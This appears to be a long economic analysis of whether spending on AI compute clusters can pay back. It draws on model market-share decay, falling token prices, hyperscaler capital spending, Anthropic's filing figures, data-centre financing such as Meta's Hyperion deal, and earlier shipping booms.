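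OpenRouter also grew faster than OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue did. If it had only matched their growth, the median version would have earned 67–78% less after a year. Stable revenue for an old model therefore depends on unusually fast market growth, which a lab can't assume will continue.

The same data show how quickly a model has to earn back its development cost. At a 10% discount rate, all the revenue a version earns after its first four weeks is worth about five months of revenue at its week-four rate if the market doesn't grow, and just over 14 months if the market grows as fast as OpenRouter did. If serving customers takes up 40% of revenue, a version that cost $1bn to develop must reach a sales rate of $1.4–4.2bn a year within about a month of launch to recover that cost.

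Labs can survive this because each version is only part of their investment. They build several versions from the same base model and keep the data, methods and skills they acquire. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead over its competitors shrinks by 39–50% a year, much more slowly than a version's share does.

Chips can outlast the models they run. A cluster can start serving a new version the day the lab releases it, so the 96% loss isn't a depreciation rate for clusters. The owner's risk is that the lab renting the cluster falls behind and can't pay, or has no reason to renew.

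### Buyers who switch easily

OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can change models by editing one line of text. Its data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use labs' own apps. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to change models more slowly, because they have to test a new one on their own work first. Users of a lab's app probably change at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers, since the lab usually makes its newest model the default.

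There is some evidence that companies switch models less often. Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud used only one model in a given month in mid-2025. For most of the others, a single model accounted for more than 90% of usage. But a company can use one model at a time and still replace it every few months.

OpenAI's business customers have also increased their use. Firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 generated about four times as many output tokens by March 2026, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). These firms pay by subscription, so OpenAI's revenue from them did not necessarily grow as much as their use.

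Labs have made much longer commitments than many of their customers have. Peterson cites reports that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract, while Anthropic has agreed to at least $518bn of infrastructure payments over about a decade. It must pay roughly 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. A cluster owner with a five-year contract therefore relies on a lab whose customers may be free to leave much sooner.

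### The finding that labs invest too little

Zhang and colleagues apply the usual test for over-investment to labs. They compare the profit a lab takes from rivals by improving its model with what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If labs set the prices that maximise their profits, the comparison depends only on market shares:

Profit taken from rivals / customers' unpaid gain = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

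In early 2026, each of the three leading labs had an average share s of 27%, and the alternatives outside the main market had a share s₀ of 19%. A lab's two leading rivals therefore held 54% of the total, which is 0.74 of the 73% that the lab didn't hold. When a lab improves its model, it takes 74 cents of profit from those rivals for every dollar of benefit customers get beyond what they pay. The lab therefore has too little incentive to improve, and a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the lab. The difference comes from customers who switch from a free or open model, because they benefit without reducing another leading lab's profit.

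The calculation assumes that rivals don't change their investment in response, and that a new version takes customers from all the others in proportion to their shares. Zhang and colleagues relaxed the first assumption in a simulation of two labs choosing when to release new versions. The labs still released them less often than would have been best for society, though for some release costs the simulation had no stable outcome.

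They also had no experiment that changed prices at random, so λ is uncertain. Their estimates range from 0.69 to about 2, depending on the method, and every value in that range leads to the same conclusion at the profit margins they observed.

In the BIS's contest model, by contrast, firms invest too much, but that model concerns spending on the whole AI race. Zhang and colleagues consider small improvements to AI models and count the gains to customers, which a cluster's builder can't use to repay its lenders.

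### What falling token prices mean for a cluster

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a token from a model of fixed quality falls by 71% a year. The fall comes almost entirely from new models that offer more for the same money. The average price that customers pay per token has fallen by only 17% a year, because they keep moving to better models.

Demirer and colleagues found an even wider gap. The lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, but throughout 2025 customers paid an average of around $1 per million input tokens and $2–4 per million output tokens.

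For a lab that owns its cluster, yearly revenue per chip is the product of four things:

R = P × W × Q × U

P is the price of a token at fixed quality, and W is the multiple of that price that customers pay because they have moved to better models. Q is the number of tokens a chip can produce in a year, and U is the share of that output the lab sells. If U stays the same, a chip's revenue holds steady only if W × Q rises as fast as P falls. P is falling by 71% a year, so W × Q has to grow about 3.4-fold every year.

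Multiplying P by 0.29 and W by 2.86 lowers the average price paid by 17%. Better models have made up for most of the fall in P, and tokens per chip have to rise by about 20% a year to make up for the rest. The table applies this to the illustrative $50bn cluster, starting from its first-year revenue of $40bn.

| Each year | P | W | Q | Change in revenue | NPV over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
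| Customers keep upgrading, and software makes chips 15% faster | × 0.29 | × 2.86 | × 1.15 | −5% | +$74bn |
| Customers keep upgrading, but chips get no faster | × 0.29 | × 2.86 | × 1 | −17% | +$47bn |
| Customers upgrade less | × 0.29 | × 1.8 | × 1.15 | −40% | +$11bn |
| Customers stop upgrading | × 0.29 | × 1 | × 1.15 | −67% | −$9bn |

Prices fall by the same 71% in every row, yet the cluster can be very profitable or never recover its cost. Its return depends mainly on whether customers keep paying more for better models. They have done so for the past two and a half years, at least on OpenRouter, but they will continue only if each improvement is worth the higher price to them.

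A better model can also raise W while lowering Q, because better models are often larger and produce fewer tokens per chip. Q covers only the chips already in the cluster, so newer and faster chips elsewhere affect the cluster's revenue only by lowering P.

### Gains from better software

Software can raise Q on existing chips. In 2026 OpenAI rewrote some of the low-level programs that run GPT-5.6 on its chips. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, this helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%, and further experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient.

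OpenAI passed on much more than that to some customers. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, by roughly 80% three weeks after launch. It cut the price of Terra, the mid-range version, by 20%. After an 80% cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as many tokens per chip to earn the same revenue. The gains it described are far smaller than that, so it either had other savings or accepted less revenue per chip to win customers.

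Customers can also spend less by using software that routes easy requests to a cheap model and only hard ones to an expensive model. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example based on typical prices in September 2026, in which the best model costs 25 times as much per token as the smallest. If 30% of a company's requests need the best model and the smallest can handle the rest, routing cuts its bill by 67%. This lowers W in the equation. The smaller model also needs fewer chips, so the lab may have spare capacity to sell to other customers.

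Token counts can fail to show this kind of saving. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform where the volume of OpenAI tokens nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The total value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15%, so the average price per token must have fallen by around 40%.

### How much more customers buy when prices fall

Optimists reply that cheaper tokens will lead customers to buy so many more that total spending rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases total consumption of it. For total spending to rise, the price elasticity of demand must be above 1.

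Suppose better software doubles the number of tokens a chip produces, and competition halves the price per token. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy 2^ε times as many tokens, which takes 2^(ε − 1) times as many chips. That is 8% more chips at an elasticity of 1.11 and 19% fewer at 0.7.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the 1.11 from companies that host the same open model, often at different prices. They compared how many tokens each company sold as prices changed from day to day, which holds the model's quality constant. But a host that cuts its price takes some customers from other hosts, so the estimate must overstate how much total demand responds to price. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the Jevons paradox probably doesn't apply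 in the short run.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also found that overall demand responds weakly to price. Companies paid high prices for important work, while hobbyists and automated systems moved to cheap models. Some very cheap models were an exception. Customers found so many new uses for them that total consumption rose sharply.

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 are a more dramatic example. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter took a further 50% off Luna and Terra, so for most of that time Luna cost 90% less than at launch and Terra 60% less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. At those prices, customers spent about 38% more on Luna and more than twice as much on Terra.

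Most of this was a gain for OpenAI rather than the industry, since about three-quarters of the market share that Luna and Terra gained came from other labs. Both models had also launched less than three weeks before the discount, so their use would probably have grown anyway. Their prices doubled when the discount ended, yet customers used 38% more tokens in the next six days than during the discount. Something other than price must have driven part of the growth.

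These studies measure responses over days or weeks. Over several years, companies can build products that wouldn't have been worth building at higher token prices. Zhang and colleagues report that the average request from a coding agent grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Cheaper tokens may have encouraged this, but agents that can take on longer tasks would also have increased the average. The long-run response to price could be much stronger than the short-run estimates, but nobody has measured it well.

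### Cheap open models

Anyone with enough chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies hosting models on OpenRouter by December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores.

Even so, most customers didn't switch to open models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. Customers may value reliability, privacy or support, or the closed models may be better in ways that tests don't measure.

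In July 2026 a CNBC investigation found that Chinese models accounted for 46% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter, according to Forkast. Many of these models are open-weight. If all the Chinese models cost 90% less than the alternatives, they would account for about 8% of spending. The true share is probably higher, because some Chinese models aren't that cheap. Kimi K3, for example, costs $15 per million output tokens, compared with $1.20 for Luna.

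The capability gap between the best model and the best open model also roughly halved between early 2024 and early 2026, from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations, according to Zhang and colleagues. If all the leading labs had stopped improving their models, each would have lost about 41% of its share in a year to open models that kept improving. With the smaller gap, the paper's formula puts the loss at 66%.

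*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) concludes that labs can no longer protect their prices because open models have caught up with the best closed ones. Prices since then only partly support this. According to *There's not enough AI* (Tunguz), Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. The Luna cut came within a week of that launch. So open models seem to be pushing down prices for ordinary work, while labs can still charge more for the most capable models.

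Open models are a greater threat to labs than to cluster owners. A customer who switches to an open model pays much less per token but may still need almost as much computing. Owners are at risk because lower token prices could leave labs unable to afford high rents. In SemiAnalysis's simulation, a lab earns about $25 per chip-hour and pays $3 in rent. If competition from open models cut the lab's prices by 90% and its chips produced the same number of tokens, it would earn about $2.50 and couldn't cover the rent. Smaller or more efficient models would produce more tokens per chip-hour, which might bring in enough to cover it.

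### Whether customers profit

Customers will keep paying for AI only if it is worth more to them than it costs. Widespread use is weak evidence that it is. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 said they were using AI tools by late 2024. But many people use AI for free, and an employee may like a tool that doesn't increase the employer's profit.

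According to 李, Morgan Stanley found that about 25% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, could quantify benefits from generative AI by the second quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier.

The increase is encouraging, but the count doesn't show how large the benefits were or whether they exceeded what the companies spent. A firm that spent $5m on AI and saved $1m could still quantify its benefit. Firms with good results also have more reason to announce them, and investors' interest in AI encourages managers to look for savings they can attribute to it. The rise from 14% to 25% could therefore come partly from better record-keeping or greater willingness to report results. The other 75% may also have benefited, since many gains are hard to measure.

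Self-reports also can't show what would have happened without AI. A company that adopts AI and reorganises a department in the same year can't easily tell which change cut its costs. Peterson describes a case in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo reported that experiments proposed by GPT-5 cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. The result is specific and valuable, but both companies had an interest in publicising it, and it covers only one production system.

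Controlled studies are better evidence of cause, because they compare people who have access to AI with similar people who don't. But as Demirer and colleagues note, research on AI's productivity effects covers particular occupations and tasks. Doing a task faster doesn't always make a company more profitable. Suppose 100 programmers who each cost $200,000 a year finish their work 10% faster. The time saved is worth $2m a year, but the company gains that much only if it employs fewer programmers or uses the time for something equally valuable. If the code takes longer to review and test, the gain is smaller.

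*Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* (2026), a review of data on companies' use of AI, warns that datasets measure different things, such as inventing AI or only using it, and can lead to different conclusions. A company that builds its own AI systems may already have been growing faster than its competitors before it built them.

Even if customers profit from a model, the price they will pay also depends on competition. A company that gains $3m a year from a model would pay up to $3m a year for it. But if a rival model gives the same result for $300,000, the company will pay about $300,000 and keep the rest. Competition among the customers themselves can keep them paying even when their profits don't rise. When every firm in an industry adopts AI, they may pass all the savings on to their own customers through lower prices. No firm then reports higher profits, but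 a firm that cancelled its subscription would have to match its rivals' lower prices without the savings.

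## What company accounts and total spending show

Customers' payments for AI have to cover rapidly growing spending, most of it by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings) at $155bn in 2022, $226bn in 2024 and $381bn in 2025. In mid-2026 the companies were on course to spend about $755bn that year.

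By October the five companies' plans were slightly larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend $720–740bn in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Adding $65bn for Oracle gives about $795bn. Some of this has little to do with AI. Amazon's $220bn also covers robots and satellites, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The five companies were also already spending about $150bn a year before the boom.

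### Spending outruns cash flow

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent more than $210bn, 84% more than a year earlier. The table compares this spending with operating cash flow (the cash their businesses bring in) and free cash flow (what remains after capital spending). Most of the figures come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). The table leaves out Oracle, whose financial quarters end in different months.

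| Company | Capital spending | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Cloud revenue and yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $76–79bn | About $42–45bn | −$33.5bn | $46.0bn, up 39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $42.3bn | −$9.1bn | $30.7bn, up 103% |
| Meta | $34.9bn | $32.8bn | −$2.1bn | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | At most $64bn | +$18.6bn | $33.2bn, up 48% |

Analysts cited in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the four companies' total capital spending at $207bn. Amazon's figure is that total minus the other three companies' spending. Microsoft's capital spending includes leased equipment that it hasn't yet paid for in cash, so its operating cash flow is probably below $64bn.

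Together the four companies spent $26bn more in the quarter than their businesses brought in. The rating agency S&P expects the largest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. Alphabet plans to raise $85bn by selling shares, and Meta is considering raising $95bn the same way.

One quarter's cash flow also includes unrelated items. Alphabet paid a $5.2bn European Union fine, and Microsoft spent about $5bn less than planned because suppliers delivered some computing capacity late.

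A persistent cash outflow doesn't show that the clusters lose money, because spending that grows fast enough exceeds receipts even when every cluster pays back in two years. If a company's spending grows by 84% every year and each cluster returns half its cost annually for five years, each year's receipts cover only 57% of that year's spending. To cover all of it, the clusters would have to pay back in less than 14 months.

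### How much revenue the spending needs

A more informative test is Wang and Chen's, which requires revenue to cover depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. Depreciation on $755bn of spending is $151bn a year over five years. A 10% return on the full amount adds $75.5bn in the first year, so the companies need about $227bn of revenue before running costs. If running costs are in the same proportion as for the illustrative cluster, they add $60bn, for a total of $287bn.

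Including running costs, the required revenue falls to about $226bn by the fifth year. If a third of the spending goes on buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the first-year requirement before running costs drops from $227bn to $189bn. These figures cover only 2026 spending, and every other year's spending requires additional revenue.

In June, Elliott (2026) found in *The Shit Returns Coming on All This AI Capex* that AI revenue had overtaken depreciation, which he called a very low bar. In the example, depreciation is only about half of the first-year requirement. Elliott calculated that AI revenue was growing by about 100% a year, and that this growth would have to accelerate over the next five years for the planned spending to earn a decent return.

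The figures for cloud revenue are more favourable. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft earned $110bn from their clouds in the third quarter of 2026, about $39bn more than a year earlier, or $157bn more at an annual rate. The three companies spent $288bn in 2025. By the test above, that spending had to bring in about $109bn of revenue in its first year, including enough to cover running costs. If all the new cloud revenue came from the 2025 spending, it was more than enough.

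This comparison makes the companies look better than it should in some ways. They bought some of the machines behind the growth in 2026, ordinary cloud services grew as well, and part of Google's increase came from selling its own AI chips to customers. But it also leaves out the value of the computing the companies use themselves, for example to produce AI answers in Google's search engine.

The three companies plan to spend about $590bn in 2026. That spending needs to bring in about $224bn of new revenue in its first year, a 51% increase on their current annual cloud revenue of $440bn. Their cloud revenue grew by 56% over the past year, so it has to keep growing almost as fast from a much larger base. Jassy told investors he expects AWS to grow by 40% in each of the next two years. The accounts are therefore fairly good evidence that existing clusters are earning enough, but much weaker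 evidence about those under construction.

### Counting the same payment twice

Adding up the revenue of every AI company would overstate how much customers spend. Suppose a bank pays a software company $100 for a coding tool, the software company pays a lab $60 for the model, and the lab pays a cloud company $30 for computing. The three sellers together report $190 in revenue, but the bank has paid only $100.

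In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0bn and spent $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure, most of which became revenue for cloud companies and other suppliers. Adding the two figures together would give almost $27bn of AI revenue from $17.0bn of sales to customers.

An analyst can avoid this by comparing the rent that cluster owners receive with what the clusters cost, or by comparing what final customers pay with the costs of everyone in the chain, including the lab's staff. The first method shows whether owners are recovering their money now. The second is a better guide to whether they can continue to, because a lab can pay rent for years with investors' money.

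*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.1bn and costs of $34bn in 2025. It says the figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. Nearly $17bn of the costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft's clusters could therefore show a fast payback even though OpenAI's revenue from its own customers didn't cover those payments.

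### What Anthropic earns from its computing

Anthropic depended on investors in the same way until recently. Its spending on computing and infrastructure was 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 55% in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

The table shows the change by quarter. It uses the filing Anthropic made in October before selling shares to the public, and an amended version described in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The first-quarter figures are calculated from the half-year totals.

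| | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.3bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Computing per dollar of revenue | About 71 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Adjusted operating margin | About −12% | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out employees' share awards and some other charges. Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter, after a $2.0bn non-cash charge for matching donations. Most of its reported $80bn loss for the first half of the year came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into shares, so that loss is a poor guide to how the business is doing. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9bn of cash in those six months, and it spent only $0.5bn on long-lived assets (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

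Anthropic had positive free cash flow while three of the four largest builders had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. This is largely because other companies own the clusters Anthropic uses. Anthropic can pay rent out of this month's sales, but an owner has to pay for the machines before they bring in any revenue.

The third quarter was less profitable because Anthropic ran short of capacity. It bought $5.0bn of computing, half of its total for the quarter, on short-term contracts at prices it described as significantly higher than those in its long-term contracts. SpaceX reported almost exactly $5.0bn of revenue in the same quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic.

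The quarterly changes are more relevant to the next cluster than the averages. Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by about $3.10 for each extra dollar it spent on computing. Between the second and third, it rose by $1.26. Average revenue per dollar of computing was still $1.72 in the third quarter, so the average alone doesn't show how far the return on new computing had fallen. However, two quarters are a short record. The fall reflects expensive emergency capacity, and some of the new computing may have gone into training models that will earn money later.

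### Revenue per gigawatt in practice

Anthropic's filing can be used to check the simulated revenue figures, but the result depends on how much computing Anthropic uses, which outsiders can only estimate. 22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026) puts Anthropic's capacity at about two gigawatts at the start of 2026. *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO* (Parekh, 2026) cites a projection of five gigawatts for the year. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68bn a year.

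| How capacity is estimated | Gigawatts in the third quarter | Revenue per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| All five gigawatts already running | 5.0 | $14bn |
| Steady growth from two gigawatts in January to five in December | 3.9 | $17.5bn |
| Computing bill divided by typical rents | 2.0–2.2 | $31–34bn |

The last row assumes that Anthropic pays the rates calculated earlier, $12–14m per megawatt-year under its long contracts and $34m for short-term capacity. It probably understates capacity if Amazon and Google, which are also Anthropic shareholders, charge it less. It is unclear whether the gigawatts in the other two rows are facility power or IT power.

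The highest of these figures is only a third of SemiAnalysis's simulated $100bn. Training explains much of the difference. Parekh reports that Anthropic expected to spend more than twice as much on training in 2026 as on serving customers, so less than a third of its computing earns money directly. With a third of the cluster serving customers, SemiAnalysis's estimate falls to about $33bn. The same adjustment cuts Morgan Stanley's figure for a lab that owns its hardware from $30.4bn to about $16bn. Both are within the range in the table, which suggests that the simulations may be reasonable estimates of what a chip earns while serving customers but poor estimates of what a whole lab earns.

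OpenAI appears to have earned less. If the $17bn it paid Microsoft in 2025 was all for computing, at $14m per megawatt-year, OpenAI used about 1.2 gigawatts and earned about $11bn per gigawatt. If some of the money was for other things, as it may have been, OpenAI used less of Microsoft's computing and earned more per gigawatt.

These revenues also have to cover the lab's staff and other costs. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and kept 15% as adjusted profit, so other costs took about 27%. The illustrative $50bn cluster has to earn $17bn a year to break even over five years. For both the cluster's owner and the lab to break even, the lab must take in about $23bn a year per gigawatt, which is near the middle of the range in the table. Anthropic's customers already pay enough for this on the lower capacity estimate, but not yet on the higher ones. If a higher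 estimate is right, the lab or the cluster's owner would eventually have to accept a loss unless revenue per gigawatt rises or clusters get cheaper.

There is a good argument that a new cluster earns more than the average one, because a lab that already has enough computing for training can use all of the extra capacity for customers it would otherwise turn away. Parekh cites estimates that a site in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable computing could bring Anthropic $1.3bn a month if it only served customers. That is $64bn a year per gigawatt of IT power, or $47bn per gigawatt of facility power. The estimate holds only while customers are waiting and Anthropic doesn't also need to expand its training, though its training bill suggests that it does need to.

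### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $540bn to $895bn, because the filing includes several overlapping measures and Anthropic signed more contracts after June. In the amended filing, commitments of all kinds total about $895bn. Of that, $214bn can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier obtaining financing, which leaves about $680bn of firmer commitments.

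Anthropic expects to pay $69.8bn of the total in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. To keep spending 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, it would need about $120bn of revenue in those 12 months. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that revenue would reach $194bn if it kept growing at the third quarter's pace and $82bn if growth slowed as it did between the second and third quarters. The committed payments would equal 36% of revenue in the first case and 85% in the second.

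Anthropic could survive the slower case for some time. Tully reports that it held $122bn in cash and short-term investments before its share sale, enough to cover about 21 months of payments at that rate. But it would again be using investors' money to pay for some of the clusters, as it did in 2025.

Cloud companies and other suppliers count many of these commitments as orders already won. Microsoft alone had $677bn of contracted future revenue in September, 73% more than a year earlier. These orders are good evidence that a cluster has a customer, but weaker evidence that enough people will buy AI, because labs sign such contracts based on their own sales forecasts.

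### How financing changes the decision

A cluster's total cost and revenue are the same no matter how its builders finance it. Financing changes who gains or loses money, which can lead a company to build a cluster it would otherwise reject.

Suppose a $50bn cluster has an equal chance of a net present value of +$15bn or −$25bn. On average it loses $5bn, so a company using its own money shouldn't build it. Now suppose a separate company owns the cluster, with $10bn from shareholders and $40bn from lenders who can claim only that company's assets. In the bad case, the shareholders lose their $10bn and the lenders lose the other $15bn. On average, the shareholders now gain $2.5bn and the lenders lose $7.5bn. Lenders who understand this will ask for higher interest or a guarantee, which shifts some of the loss away from them.

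Builders are borrowing much more than they used to. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms raised $243bn from bonds in 2025, up from $79bn in 2023. Private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and the bond market, had about $200bn of loans outstanding to AI-related firms. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* estimates that specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35bn against their chips and other assets. Those lenders rely on both the rent that customers pay to use the chips and the chips' resale value, which would probably fall together in a glut.

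Van Nieuwerburgh argues that leases and separate vehicles rearrange risk without removing it. A hyperscaler can report little debt while the companies that own its data centres are heavily indebted. Anthropic's landlords are in a similar position. By June, Anthropic had signed $321bn of leases that hadn't started, up from $50bn six months earlier, and the landlords borrow against those leases. Some of its power and data-centre contracts run for 20 years, but its chip leases last only five. If Anthropic can't keep paying, the owner of a power plant built for one of its sites would need another large customer in the same place.

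Suppliers also finance their own customers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, sell it computing, buy its models and compete with it. Suppose a cloud company spends $10bn on a cluster and invests another $10bn in a lab, which uses the money to rent the cluster for a year. The cloud company reports $10bn of revenue, so the cluster seems to have paid for itself in 12 months, before running costs. But the company has paid out $20bn and received only $10bn of its own money back. It has also gained a stake in the lab, and whether that stake is worth $10bn depends on what the lab's customers pay in later years.

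This is a serious objection to treating OpenAI's 2025 payments as evidence of customer demand. It applies less to Anthropic in 2026, because its operating cash flow was positive in the first half of the year even after payments for computing. Suppliers' investments may still have helped Anthropic sign much larger contracts than it could have alone.

### Who would lose money on Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how these arrangements divide a loss. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm, own 80% of the $27bn project, and Meta owns 20% (Fortune, 2025). A financing vehicle called Beignet borrowed $27.3bn for the project at 6.58% interest (High Yield Harry, *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*). Meta will lease and run the site.

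Meta starts paying rent in June 2029, under five leases of four years each, and doesn't have to renew any of them. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* explains that Meta persuaded the other investors to accept such short leases by guaranteeing the site's value for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during that time and the site is worth less than the guaranteed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. findvalue23's *Study* adds that Meta covers construction costs beyond 105% of the budget and owes full rent even if the site opens late, though it gets credits for this that reduce its later payments.

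The table shows what would happen if Meta left in 2033, at the end of the first lease. It assumes a guaranteed value of $24bn and an $18bn cap on Meta's payment. Both amounts are invented for the example.

| Value of the site in 2033 | Meta pays | Site and payment together | Shortfall for Blue Owl and lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24bn | $0 | $24bn | $0 |
| $12bn | $12bn | $24bn | $0 |
| $4bn | $18bn | $22bn | $2bn |

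Meta's shareholders therefore take the first and largest losses, although other investors own four-fifths of the project. Blue Owl and the lenders lose money only if the site's value falls very far or Meta can't pay. WSJ's *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street* called this protection extraordinary, because shareholders in a project, like Blue Owl, normally take the first loss.

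Meta gets flexibility and a smaller reported debt in return. It doesn't have to record the guarantee as a liability unless a payment becomes probable, according to kendoble (2026), in *Writing · AI / Automation / Tech*. But a payment would become probable in a glut, when Meta's other data centres would also be losing value. When deciding whether to build Hyperion, Meta should count the rent and the likely cost of the guarantee much as it would count $27bn of its own spending.

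The deal's popularity with lenders is weak evidence about the return on AI computing. S&P rated the bonds one notch below Meta's own debt because Meta is obliged to pay under the lease. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) observes that investors price the Hyperion bonds closer to American government debt than to AI. These investors are lending against Meta's advertising profits, which would still support the bonds even if nobody needed the computing.

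### What the spending implies about productivity

If the companies are investing rationally, their total spending also shows how much they expect from AI. Wachter and Wachter use this reasoning to estimate a 2.7-fold rise in the AI sector's productivity. In their model, companies whose machines become twice as productive want twice as much capital, so the growth of capital shows the rise in productivity.

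They begin with the $155bn that the five companies spent in 2022, and assume it only replaced equipment that was losing 25% of its value a year. That implies a starting capital stock K of $620bn. If productivity multiplies by A, the companies raise their capital to A × K in the first year and then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three. Setting the cost of this equal to total investment I from 2024 to 2027 gives:

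A = (I/K + 1 − δ) / (1 + 3δ)

Here δ is the 25% yearly loss of value and I is $2,452bn, so A is 4.70 divided by 1.75, or about 2.7. The required return doesn't appear in the formula because it affects desired capital equally before and after the change.

The total includes an estimate of $1,090bn for 2027, which the companies haven't announced. Leaving out that year and adjusting the formula to three years gives a rise of about twofold. The result also assumes that all of the 2022 spending was AI investment. If half of it was for other purposes, and that amount stayed the same in later years, the same formula gives 4.4.

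The calculation assumes that companies have judged correctly, so it would count overspending as a productivity gain. If they all misjudged demand and spent twice as much, the formula would give a fivefold rise. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this, noting that the spending may be a bubble, like the fibre-optic construction of the late 1990s, or the result of several companies each preparing to win the same market. They also say that cautious managers may be investing too little, which would make the estimate too low.

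The figures for individual companies are another reason for doubt. Applied to each company separately, the formula implies that productivity rose twofold at Amazon, 3.6-fold at Microsoft and sixfold at Oracle. These companies sell similar computing and can buy many of the same chips, so AI is unlikely to have helped Oracle three times as much as Amazon. Oracle may simply be growing from a small base by taking market share from competitors. If so, its spending reflects that shift in business, which the formula counts as productivity.

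Sales provide an independent check on the model, in which the AI sector's yearly output rises from about $870bn before the boom to about $2.3tn once the 2027 investment is in use. Businesses spent $168bn on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $670bn at an annual rate, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). The gap between these figures overstates how much sales still have to grow, because the model's AI sector also includes companies outside the cloud business, such as Meta, that earn their return through advertising.

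## What earlier investment booms show

Owners of dry bulk ships, which carry coal, grain and iron ore, have often faced the same decision as cluster builders. Earnings jump when demand exceeds the fleet's capacity, and any owner can order more ships, but a new ship takes one to four years to arrive. In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2015) found that when earnings were high between 1976 and 2010, used ships were expensive and owners ordered many new ones, and low returns followed. They measured returns as what an owner made by buying a ship, leasing it out and selling it one to three years later, minus the return on Treasury bills.

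### Ships that paid back in 15 months

*Sinking Ships* (Doshchyn, 2023) extended the same records to 2020. A medium-sized, five-year-old ship cost $34m on average, in 2011 dollars. At the highest rates in the data, it earned $26.9m a year after crew costs and depreciation. A ship bought at the average price would then have paid for itself in about 15 months, as fast as Huang's cluster.

Few owners could have bought at that price during a boom, when used ships sold for as much as $103m. High earnings also faded, with an average of 44% of earnings above the normal level remaining after one year and 17% after two. In the busiest year, orders for new ships, net of cancellations and scrapping, equalled 42% of the existing fleet. Over the worst two years, an owner ended up with 68% less than if they had held Treasury bills.

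Greenwood and Hanson attribute the low returns to two mistakes by shipowners. Owners expected surges in demand to last longer than they did, and they gave too little weight to the ships their competitors were ordering. In the 2013 version of the paper, Greenwood and Hanson's model fit the data only when it included both mistakes.

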